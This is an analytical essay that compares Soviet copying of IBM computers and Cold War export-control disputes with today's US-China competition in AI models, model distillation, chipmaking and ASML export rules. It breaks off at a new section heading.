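V. K. Levin, who led the first design study, gives his account in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He recalls that in January 1967 a commission concluded that Soviet engineers would have to copy the structure of a foreign computer exactly if they wanted to use its software. Until the end of 1969 the government also considered licences from ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany, which made similar machines at lower prices. But the government did not find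 the foreign currency in time, and IBM's designs were far better documented, with translated manuals on sale even in ordinary Soviet bookshops. Levin adds that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write comparable operating systems.

Accounts differ on when Moscow decided to copy foreign computers. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences leaked the decision about five years before its official date of December 1969. Cappiello's University of Maryland thesis, following the historian Anne Fitzpatrick, dates a "Make-or-Take" decision to 1967, when a government resolution made foreign computers part of the plan to raise production. The three dates probably mark an early preference (about 1964), a policy (1967) and a final commitment (1969).

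### How engineers built the copies

The new family was officially called the Unified System but is better known as Ryad, from the Russian for "row". Five East European countries agreed to help build it, but reluctantly, because they already had their own computer programmes, some based on Western licences.

*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls the Ryad family "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the engineers reproduced IBM's instructions and data formats but built the machines from their own circuits, which ran at different speeds from IBM's. Microcode, the lowest layer of software, breaks each instruction into steps for particular circuits, so IBM's microcode was practically useless on these machines and Soviet programmers had to write their own.

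The results were uneven. An East German model, the ES-1040, ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, while Hungarian users failed to run a System/360 program on the smaller ES-1020. Soviet programmers left the system commands in English, so some operators kept a dictionary beside them. Western experts judged that adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them.

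Western publications also misled the designers. For the large ES-1050, they chose circuit boards with 12 layers, probably because so many Western articles had praised multilayer boards. American designers typically used no more than four layers for a similar number of components, because each extra layer meant more defective boards in production. For long periods after installation, some ES-1050s barely worked.

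Factories struggled to make even the simpler models in quantity. The CIA inferred from Soviet statements that the goal was 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but in 1973 it expected only a few hundred. The ES-1030 cost about $1.2 million at the official exchange rate, roughly five times as much as its IBM counterpart. The plant in Minsk that was supposed to build Ryads kept making an obsolete model instead.

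By 1980 the CIA expected the lag to grow. It forecast that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a difference of about 15 years.

### Did copying cause the lag?

The historian Chris Miller, whom *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites, argues that copying kept the Soviet Union behind, because the technology had advanced by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western product and the factory to make it. The timing of Ryad supports him, since IBM introduced its next family, the System/370, in 1970, before the first Ryads went into production. CIA analysts also predicted in 1973 that Soviet industrial practices would freeze the design.

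Others think copying mainly reflected an existing lag. Soviet leaders looked abroad because, as they acknowledged in 1967, earlier efforts had failed and the gap was still growing. Levin defends the decision to copy in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, crediting it with pushing Soviet industry towards international standards for tapes, cards and discs. He also disputes a popular history by Boris Malinovsky that emphasises a bitter fight over whether to follow IBM or ICL, saying the two designs were so alike that the choice between them hardly mattered. Levin had a stake in defending the decision because he headed the original study, but the 1973 CIA analysts, who had no such stake, also called the concept sound.

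Several Western companies had built successful machines on the System/360's design before Moscow made its final commitment in 1969, so copying the design did not in itself take seven years. Making the parts, coordinating the factories and adapting the software slowed the Soviet Union, and an original design would have required most of that work too. East Germany's engineers, who were better at this work, gave the ES-1040 a combination of features that no single IBM model had.

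Still, copying meant that the bloc's other computer projects lost priority, and by the Soviet count 300,000 people worked on Ryad. Nobody can know what they would have built otherwise. On this evidence, copying did not create the gap, but it probably made the gap harder to close because it tied Soviet users to a design that IBM controlled and kept changing.

### Why the technology did not spread

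The Soviet Union was worse at absorbing foreign technology than at obtaining it. According to the CIA, Soviet programmers had translated a great deal of IBM's system software by 1980 without significantly improving it.

Factory managers had little reason to risk missing their production quotas by switching to Ryad computers. The ES-1020 had about the same computing power as the older Minsk-32 but cost nearly twice as much and needed more skilled staff.

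Civilian demand was also weak. Time magazine reported that the Soviet State Bank, the world's largest banking operation, had no modern computerised system for processing cheques. Shops had no charge accounts to computerise, and Aeroflot had bought American computers for its international reservations but had not computerised its domestic ones. Levin recalls that few potential users, if any, could name a concrete problem that urgently needed a computer. In the West, banks and airlines paid for better machines and complained when they failed, so manufacturers learned what to improve.

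Soviet computer plants depended on other factories for circuits, disc drives and printers, but no single authority made them work together. Producing 3,000 small Ryads a year would have taken about 10,000 disc units, yet Soviet output of these was negligible in 1972. Military producers also competed for the best circuits. IBM supplied its customers with software and maintenance along with hardware, while Soviet users had to solve many problems alone, and their solutions seldom reached other users.

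### Huawei and SMIC without the best machines

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it uses older deep ultraviolet machines. These can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds cost and produces more faulty chips.

SMIC nevertheless made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 phone, which surprised American officials in 2023. Lind and Mastanduno report that it also made Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip and later moved on to 5-nanometre chips. Smaller numbers mean newer generations. By then TSMC had reached 3 nanometres, and a much higher share of its chips were usable.

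SMIC, like Soviet chipmakers, depends on foreign equipment, some of which Chinese buyers stockpiled before export rules tightened. But SMIC got more out of that equipment than Western governments had expected, and Huawei had to sell the phone containing SMIC's chips to people who could have bought another brand. Huawei has also hired many former employees of ASML and other toolmakers for a 30,000-person research centre, where it hopes to build its own lithography machines. It is still uncertain whether Huawei can do this at scale, and until it can, Chinese factories will have trouble matching TSMC.

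### DeepSeek and the change of opinion

Many Americans changed their minds about Chinese AI in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Experts compared it to OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek had used far fewer and less advanced chips. Investors concluded that AI might need less hardware than they had thought, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day, a record for an American company. Gul puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion.

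Chinese companies could still buy the H800, a fairly powerful chip, until late 2023, so R1 did not show what a good laboratory could do without such chips. Many commentators nonetheless took R1 as proof that the controls had failed.

DeepSeek's origins also set it apart from Ryad. Alvin Graylin, writing for Asia Society, says that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about what the company was doing before it became famous. Soviet planners chose one design for the whole bloc, whereas Chinese companies try many approaches and compete for the same customers.

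### How far behind are Chinese models?

For much of 2026 the gap seemed to be closing. Graylin said that spring that it had shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two to three, although Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that it was "several months or more". According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6 per cent worse than American ones in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described a lag of just a few months. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent.

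By December, however, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, or 28 per cent lower. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), notes that part of the gap comes from a change in the test. In late October Artificial Analysis added more practical software engineering, scientific tasks, difficult reasoning and unpublished questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth in the world on the old version and ranked 12th on the new one.

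Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the new version is fairer because it gives more weight to long, difficult work. If he is right, earlier scores made Chinese models look closer to American ones than they were. Developers can also tune a model to do well on published questions, so unpublished questions are a better test of its ability.

The number of months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast the leading score is rising. An 18-point gap equals nine months if the leading score rises by two points a month, but only four and a half if it rises by four. Estimates for late 2026 mostly fall between six and nine months, which is longer than Graylin's figure from the spring but very short by Soviet standards.

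### What the download figures count

Chinese open-weight models have spread much further than you would expect from their test scores. Asia Society reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 versions modified by other people.

Neither number counts users. One company may download the same files many times, and automated systems do so routinely, while thousands of people may use a single copy. Many derivatives are minor experiments. The figures also leave out closed models such as ChatGPT, which nobody can download, so they cannot show whether Chinese models are more popular overall. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. That figure measures use, but only among OpenRouter's customers, who can easily switch to a cheaper model.

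Stronger evidence is that American companies build on Chinese models. The coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several such launches. There was no comparable American demand for Soviet Ryad computers.

### Distillation and the six companies

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, discards the poor answers and trains a "student" model to produce answers like the good ones. The developer can reuse an expensive answer from the teacher repeatedly as training material.

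AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further. This method, called distillation, cannot transfer everything the teacher model can do, and the student model still needs computing power. Distillation is common and not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

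In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports the agencies' allegation that the companies had taken billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

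Chinese officials had already answered the complaint in July, at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the American campaign as a way to justify further sanctions, this time on models and algorithms.

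The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Graylin points out that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, which makes it hard to believe that they mostly copy.

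Billions of tokens would be a small share of the trillions on which developers train large models, but even a few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a model how to approach hard problems. Those answers may be the most valuable part of its training.

A better test would be to see what happens when American companies block distillation. If it is the main cause of Chinese progress, Chinese models should fall behind within a few months, most of all in skills they had been learning from American ones. The gap did seem to widen in late 2026, as American companies cracked down. But Chinese developers were also short of chips, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its index, either of which could also explain the wider gap. Qi suspects another cause, which is that American companies now use their own AI to develop better models. For now, distillation looks important, but nobody has shown that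 it explains most of the progress.

### Does a copier always stay behind?

Someone who can only copy a technology must wait for the original, so they lag by at least the time copying takes. The lag grows if the leader improves faster than the copier can follow. With Ryad, the copying took years. How far China faces the same lag depends on the product.

| What kept Ryad behind | Chinese AI models | Chinese AI chips |
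|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the original took years | Developers can start collecting a new model's answers on the day it comes out | Factories need rare machines and years of practice |
| The copier had inferior parts | Fewer and weaker chips limit training, but the teacher's answers work on any hardware | SMIC lacks the best lithography machines |
| Customers did not demand better products | Many companies compete for users | Huawei has eager buyers, many of whom would prefer Nvidia |
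| The copier was tied to an old design | Developers can change teachers, unless the owners shut them out | Chipmakers are tied to the equipment they can get |

Software can also be hard to copy when it has to run on different hardware. The Soviet Union spent years adapting IBM's operating systems to its different circuits. Distillation avoids this problem because the student model learns from text. But Chinese companies may face it when they adapt their models to Huawei's chips, which need different software from Nvidia's.

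In one way, Chinese developers are more vulnerable than the Soviets were, because the owner of a closed model can cut off a customer at any time, while Soviet engineers could study an IBM computer for as long as they had it. Downloaded models are safer because nobody can take them back. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

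A developer that only distils will therefore probably stay behind, though perhaps only by months. One that also does original research can use distillation to catch up cheaply and put its effort into other work. Chinese laboratories clearly do some distillation and some original research. The Cold War is a much better guide to China's chips than to its models, because China remains well behind in the restricted chip technology.

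### Did the controls speed up Chinese innovation?

Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the controls may be making China more innovative. Short of good chips, Chinese companies have written more efficient code, linked large numbers of weaker processors and combined chips of different types. Graylin makes the same argument about DeepSeek. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, is more cautious, leaving open whether China's emphasis on open models and rapid deployment is a strategic preference or a response to necessity.

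Much of this could have happened without American export controls. Chinese developers have less money as well as fewer chips. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan. A company with Alibaba's budget has reason to economise whatever the export rules are. China's main state fund for chipmaking dates from 2014, five years before Washington restricted sales to Huawei. China also came to supply about 80 per cent of the world's lithium-ion batteries without the pressure of an American embargo.

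Comparing companies would help separate the two explanations. If scarcity drives innovation, Chinese laboratories with few Nvidia chips should have found more ways to save computing power than equally well-funded ones with large stocks. If American laboratories with plentiful chips improved their efficiency just as quickly, scarcity would explain little. Researchers could also examine whether Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment gained ground faster in the tools that Washington restricted than in similar unrestricted tools, after allowing for earlier trends.

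Even if the controls encouraged innovation, they may still have set Chinese AI back overall. Suppose a company learns to train a model with half the computing power, but the controls leave it with a third of the chips it would otherwise have had. It can train only two-thirds as many models. Chinese laboratories also tend to publish their methods, so American companies can apply the same savings to far more chips. The case that controls backfire is stronger for chipmaking, where companies publish less and Chinese toolmakers gain a protected home market.

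## Allies that trade with the rival: Soviet gas and Chinese chipmaking

In 1982 four West European governments backed companies that were defying American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline. In 2026 the Dutch government is fighting an American bill that would restrict ASML's sales to China much further. In both periods American allies traded with the rival, and Washington tried to stop some of that trade by applying American law to foreign companies. But Washington now has more leverage over such companies, and China can hurt countries that side with Washington far more than the Soviet Union could.

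### The Siberian pipeline

By 1981 West Germany, France and Italy wanted to buy large amounts of gas from western Siberia through a new pipeline. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 had shown them how much they relied on Middle Eastern oil. The pipeline would also bring orders to their steel and engineering companies during a recession. West European banks would lend the Soviet Union the money for pipe and compressors, to be repaid from gas sales.

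Ronald Reagan's officials objected that selling gas would earn Moscow hard currency and give it leverage over its customers. West Germany expected to get about 30 per cent of its gas from the Soviet Union, but that would be only 5 or 6 per cent of its total energy.

After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Gas loses pressure as it travels, so the pipeline needed compressor stations along its length, and the European companies building turbines for them relied on rotors from General Electric. GE had delivered only some of the rotors, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make the same ones and could supply more.

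In June 1982 Reagan closed this gap by extending the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies making goods under American licences, even if they had already signed contracts. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the reaction of Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally in Europe: "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Europeans also pointed out that Reagan had lifted Carter's grain embargo in 1981, so American farmers could sell to the Soviet Union while European factories lost orders.

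Britain used a 1980 law to order John Brown Engineering and three other companies to ignore the ban. France requisitioned compressors from Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, and Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, another Texan-owned company, to deliver ground-vibration sensors bound for the Soviet Union. The court held that American ownership alone did not give Washington authority over a Dutch company under international law.

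Washington responded by cutting off several of the companies from American oil and gas technology. Dresser France faced a penalty whichever government it obeyed.

Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. He announced that the allies would sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, would tighten controls on strategic technology and would coordinate their lending to Moscow. France denied having agreed to any bargain. In May 1983 the members of the International Energy Agency agreed to avoid relying too much on any one gas supplier, but the pipeline went ahead and its gas reached Western Europe in 1984.

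Washington had failed to stop the project, but the alliance survived. In late 1983 Britain and West Germany accepted new American nuclear missiles despite huge protests at home. Both governments had defied Washington over gas a year earlier, but they still depended on the United States for their defence.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the French

European governments openly defended sales of the pipeline equipment, which CoCom did not ban. Meanwhile, companies in Japan and Norway were secretly selling banned machines to Moscow.

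In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could move along nine axes, so they could shape large ship propellers very precisely. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the computers. Toshiba Machine falsely told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983. The scheme began to come to light in 1985, when a former employee of one of the trading companies involved wrote to CoCom.

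A fast-turning propeller creates bubbles in the water, which make a noise when they collapse. A more accurately shaped blade can turn faster before this happens, so the submarine is harder to hear. American officials blamed the machines for the quieter Soviet submarines of the 1980s, and some people estimated that regaining the American lead would cost as much as $30 billion.

The machines probably explain only part of the change. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and their designers had also reduced noise from engines and pumps. Moscow knew from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who had been selling it secrets since the late 1960s, that the Americans could hear its submarines. The machines may have helped the Soviets make good propellers faster and in greater numbers, but nobody has shown how much quieter they made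 any submarine.

According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Toshiba had refused Soviet requests for such equipment until it learned that French firms were selling similar machines in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government's excuses were that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been "in vogue" and that CoCom "did not work very well". When several companies can supply the same machine, each can reason that refusing an order would only hand it to a competitor.

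The Japanese and Norwegian companies received most of the punishment. In the summer of 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban all of Toshiba's products. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year. A Japanese court fined the company 2 million yen and gave two employees suspended sentences.

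The law Congress passed in 1988 was much milder than the Senate's version, partly because American companies that bought Toshiba's components lobbied against a wider ban. It named no French company, but for three years it barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market and their parent companies from US government contracts.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

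ASML builds its lithography machines in the Netherlands, but some of their most important parts are American. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes light sources for them. Washington can claim authority over foreign products like these under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which dates from 1959. The rule works as follows:

1. The US government controls the export of certain American technology, software and equipment.
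2. A foreign company uses some of it to make a product, or makes the product in a plant whose main equipment depends on it.
3. American law treats the result as a "direct product" of American technology, even if it has never been in the United States.
4. If the product is going to a country, buyer or use that Washington has restricted, the company needs an American licence.
5. If the company sells it without one, Washington can fine the company, prosecute it or stop others from supplying it with American goods.

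Washington can also claim authority over a product because of its American content, but for most goods going to China it does so only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of the value. A €60 million machine with €3 million of such parts (5 per cent) would fall outside American control. In October 2023 the Biden administration cut the threshold to zero for some advanced lithography equipment, so even one controlled part could be enough.

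In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. A foreign machine could now fall under American export controls because it contained a chip made with American technology, as nearly all chips are. But the administration exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, so Dutch and Japanese companies can still make some sales to China that their American competitors cannot.

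In 1982, Washington claimed authority over foreign companies largely because of who owned them or what they had agreed to in a licence. The newer rules apply even to a company with no American owners, as long as it uses American technology. European courts might find these rules no more lawful than the pipeline sanctions, but they are harder to defy because ASML needs a continuing supply of American parts, whereas Alsthom already knew how to make GE's rotors.

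Companies had also become more cautious by 2019, when Congress passed sanctions against Nord Stream 2, a Russian gas pipeline to Germany. Allseas, the Swiss-based company laying the pipe, stopped work at once. European leaders protested, but no government ordered it to continue the way Britain had ordered John Brown to. Russia finished the pipeline with its own ships in 2021, more than a year late.

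Washington's leverage over ASML is limited, though. The US government could blacklist John Brown without doing much harm to American industry, but cutting off ASML completely would hurt Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes with ASML's machines. That threat is therefore not very credible. Washington could more credibly threaten to withhold American parts only from machines bound for China.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

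In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld a licence for ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China, and ASML has never sold one there. Because ASML is the only company that makes these machines, Washington had to persuade only one government.

The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that SMIC uses have been harder to control because China had already bought many of them and the Japanese company Nikon makes them too. The most important are immersion machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the chip.

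The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022 without its allies, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither country named China as the target in its rules.

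Neither government was eager to do this. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the American controls, describes both countries as dragged into the contest. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a former Biden administration official as saying that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress", with extraterritorial controls as "hammers in the background".

Almost 11 months passed between the American and Dutch rules, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 46 per cent in the third quarter of 2023. Some of this increase came from old orders that ASML could fill because other customers had postponed theirs. But CoCom's joint decisions would have left buyers much less time to stockpile.

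In October 2023 Washington used its new zero threshold to restrict sales of two older immersion models to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands brought these models under its own licensing system in September 2024. This moved Dutch policy closer to American policy but left the licensing decisions to Dutch officials.

The two governments have also argued about maintenance. Lithography machines need spare parts, adjustments and software updates, so stopping ASML from servicing them could weaken factories that China has already equipped. American officials asked ASML to stop, though that would break contracts that included maintenance in the sale. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which supports tighter controls, argues that China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines that need constant servicing. A servicing ban could therefore do damage much sooner than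 a sales ban. It would also give Chinese companies a strong reason to learn to repair the machines themselves.

### Exceptions for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

American export controls on chipmaking equipment threatened allied companies with factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi, and TSMC makes older kinds of processor in Nanjing. The Biden administration gave all three one-year waivers in October 2022 and later let them import equipment indefinitely. SK Hynix's chairman had said "we won't be able to recover" from losing the Chinese market.

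At the end of 2025, the Trump administration replaced the indefinite permissions with licences for 2026. The factories could keep running, but the companies would have to reapply each year. This gives Washington regular leverage over South Korea and Taiwan, whose help it needs.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* compares these waivers to CoCom's exceptions and argues that the waivers weaken enforcement. The waivers do leave some advanced equipment in China, but it stays with allied companies, which have good reason to keep their methods from Chinese competitors. Most of CoCom's exceptions, by contrast, let Soviet bloc customers own the equipment.

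### The MATCH Act

American controls on chipmaking equipment have changed little since December 2024, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress tried to change that with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions, with one possible extension of 90 days. If an ally did not, American officials would have to apply the restrictions to that country's equipment.

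As introduced, the bill covers every immersion machine, however old or imprecise. It would also stop companies from supplying or servicing a much wider range of equipment at China's advanced chip factories and at any plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei or several other companies. Its definition of servicing includes training and remote troubleshooting. It would exempt factories that foreign companies already run in China, which would protect Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Washington could lift its restrictions on an ally that later adopted restrictions of its own, and the law would expire after five years.

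The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, argues that allied companies are selling China replacements for the American tools it can no longer buy. American companies made the same complaint about European and Japanese competitors during the Cold War, often with good reason. When an export control shifts a sale from a Californian company to a Dutch one, the American company loses money and China still gets the equipment.

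The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision for it. In November its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He has been working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, he plans to consider countermeasures with the rest of the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Reuters, as cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

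This is more cautious than Britain's response in 1982. Sjoerdsma has not said he would order ASML to keep selling, and such an order would help little if ASML could not get American parts.

China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales. ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €11.7 billion, or about €47 billion at an annual rate. A fifth of that is a little over €9 billion, so the estimate assumes that ASML would lose most or all of its Chinese business. Strong demand for AI chips might allow ASML to make up some of the loss elsewhere. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would also push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster.

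In early December, congressional negotiators included the MATCH Act in the text of the annual defence bill, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby against the act in Washington (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026). The Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry*, published on 9 December, warns that the act could still fail in Congress or that Trump could veto the bill containing it. The think tank wants European governments to reject the act but negotiate a joint policy on China, because those governments have also become more suspicious of Beijing.

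The Dutch can also ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines when Washington has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of American AI chips to China. Europeans made much the same point in 1982 about American grain sales to the Soviet Union. The criticism is fair when applied to the administration but weaker when applied to Congress, since the defence bill also contains two measures aimed at American chip exports.

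### What China can withhold

The Soviet Union could have cut off Western Europe's gas, but it would have hurt itself badly because oil and gas earned most of its hard currency. China can put pressure on other countries with much less harm to itself by restricting exports of gallium and rare earths. It produces about 98 per cent of the world's newly refined gallium and refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Foreign factories that make chips, motors and weapons cannot easily do without these materials, yet they bring in little money relative to the size of China's economy.

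| Start or announcement | What China restricted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium, used in chips and infrared equipment | China banned sales to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for about a year in November 2025 |
| December 2023 | Some kinds of graphite, used in batteries | China kept the licence requirement but suspended extra checks on American buyers in November 2025 |
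| September 2024 | Antimony, used in ammunition and flame retardants | As for gallium and germanium |
| February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | The licence requirement survived the 2025 truce |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and magnets containing them | The licence requirement survived, but China agreed to make licences easier to get |
| October 2025 (announced) | Five more rare earths, processing equipment, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | China suspended these rules for a year in November 2025 |
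| January 2026 | Dual-use goods for Japanese military users | The truce with Washington did not cover this |

China's export rules of October 2025 copied the American approach. A foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, or $10 of a $10,000 motor.

China's mineral controls have disrupted foreign carmakers. In May 2025 Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets, and Suzuki halted production of one of its cars in Japan. Washington then made concessions to Beijing in trade talks, on both chips and blacklisted companies. The minerals were probably not the only reason for these concessions, because China had imposed the April controls in response to American tariffs and the two sides were bargaining over many things at once.

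Washington kept its main controls on chips and chipmaking equipment despite China's mineral controls, and the Dutch and Japanese controls also stayed in place. Traders also got around the mineral controls. After China banned antimony sales to the United States, American imports from Thailand and Mexico jumped, and much of that antimony had probably come from China.

Mineral controls also encourage other countries to find new suppliers. Japan got about 90 per cent of its rare earths from China before a dispute in 2010 and cut that to around 60 per cent over the next decade or so. In 2025 the US Department of Defense bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But mines and refineries take years to build, so China will keep much of its leverage for some time.

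China has also put direct pressure on the Netherlands. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, saying it feared the company's technology would leave Europe. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finishes most of the company's chips. These were simple, cheap chips of a kind few politicians had worried about, but carmakers in several countries ran short of them. The Dutch suspended their intervention in November, after China had begun to let some shipments through.

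### Is coordination harder now?

Members of CoCom did at most 10 per cent of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It accounts for about 20 per cent of Japan's and South Korea's trade in goods, but only roughly 8 or 9 per cent of Germany's, which is below the Cold War maximum.

Total trade is also a poor measure of how badly a cut-off would hurt. Total Dutch exports to China are modest, but ASML depends on China for a fifth of its sales. Nexperia's exports were a tiny part of world trade, yet stopping them disrupted car factories.

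Besides trade, *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives two reasons for pessimism: the allies disagree about the threat, and they have no committee like CoCom. Soviet forces were stationed in the middle of Germany, whereas China poses no direct military threat to Germany or the Netherlands. Japan fears China and has a territorial dispute with it, while South Korea worries about provoking Beijing and being drawn into a war. Without a committee, Washington negotiates with each government separately. South Korea has no comparable controls of its own, though its companies have cut some exports to comply with American rules.

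The main counterargument is that so few companies make the equipment China needs. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the MATCH Act's primary targets. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats the concentration of advanced technology among the United States and its allies as a similarity with the Cold War, which understates how much has changed. In the 1980s, companies in several allied countries could make advanced milling machines, and French sales helped persuade Toshiba to break the rules. Today only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, so no competitor can undercut a Dutch ban on selling them.

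The record since 2019 supports both arguments. The EUV ban has held for seven years without a committee, even though ASML does a lot of business in China. Controls on immersion machines came late, left out many models and still divide the allies. The number of suppliers may explain some of this difference, but the cost of compliance probably matters more. ASML has had plenty of other customers for its EUV machines, while China has been one of the biggest buyers of its older ones.

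So far, the allies are behaving much as they did in the Cold War. They keep their most sensitive equipment from the rival, sell it a great deal else and quarrel with Washington about what to restrict. The MATCH Act would test how much further Washington can push them. *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) calls allied unity "a wasting asset under sanctions stress". The pipeline dispute suggests that an alliance can recover from a good deal of such stress, but the MATCH Act could last five years, far longer than Reagan's sanctions, which he withdrew after five months.

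## Two AI groupings: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

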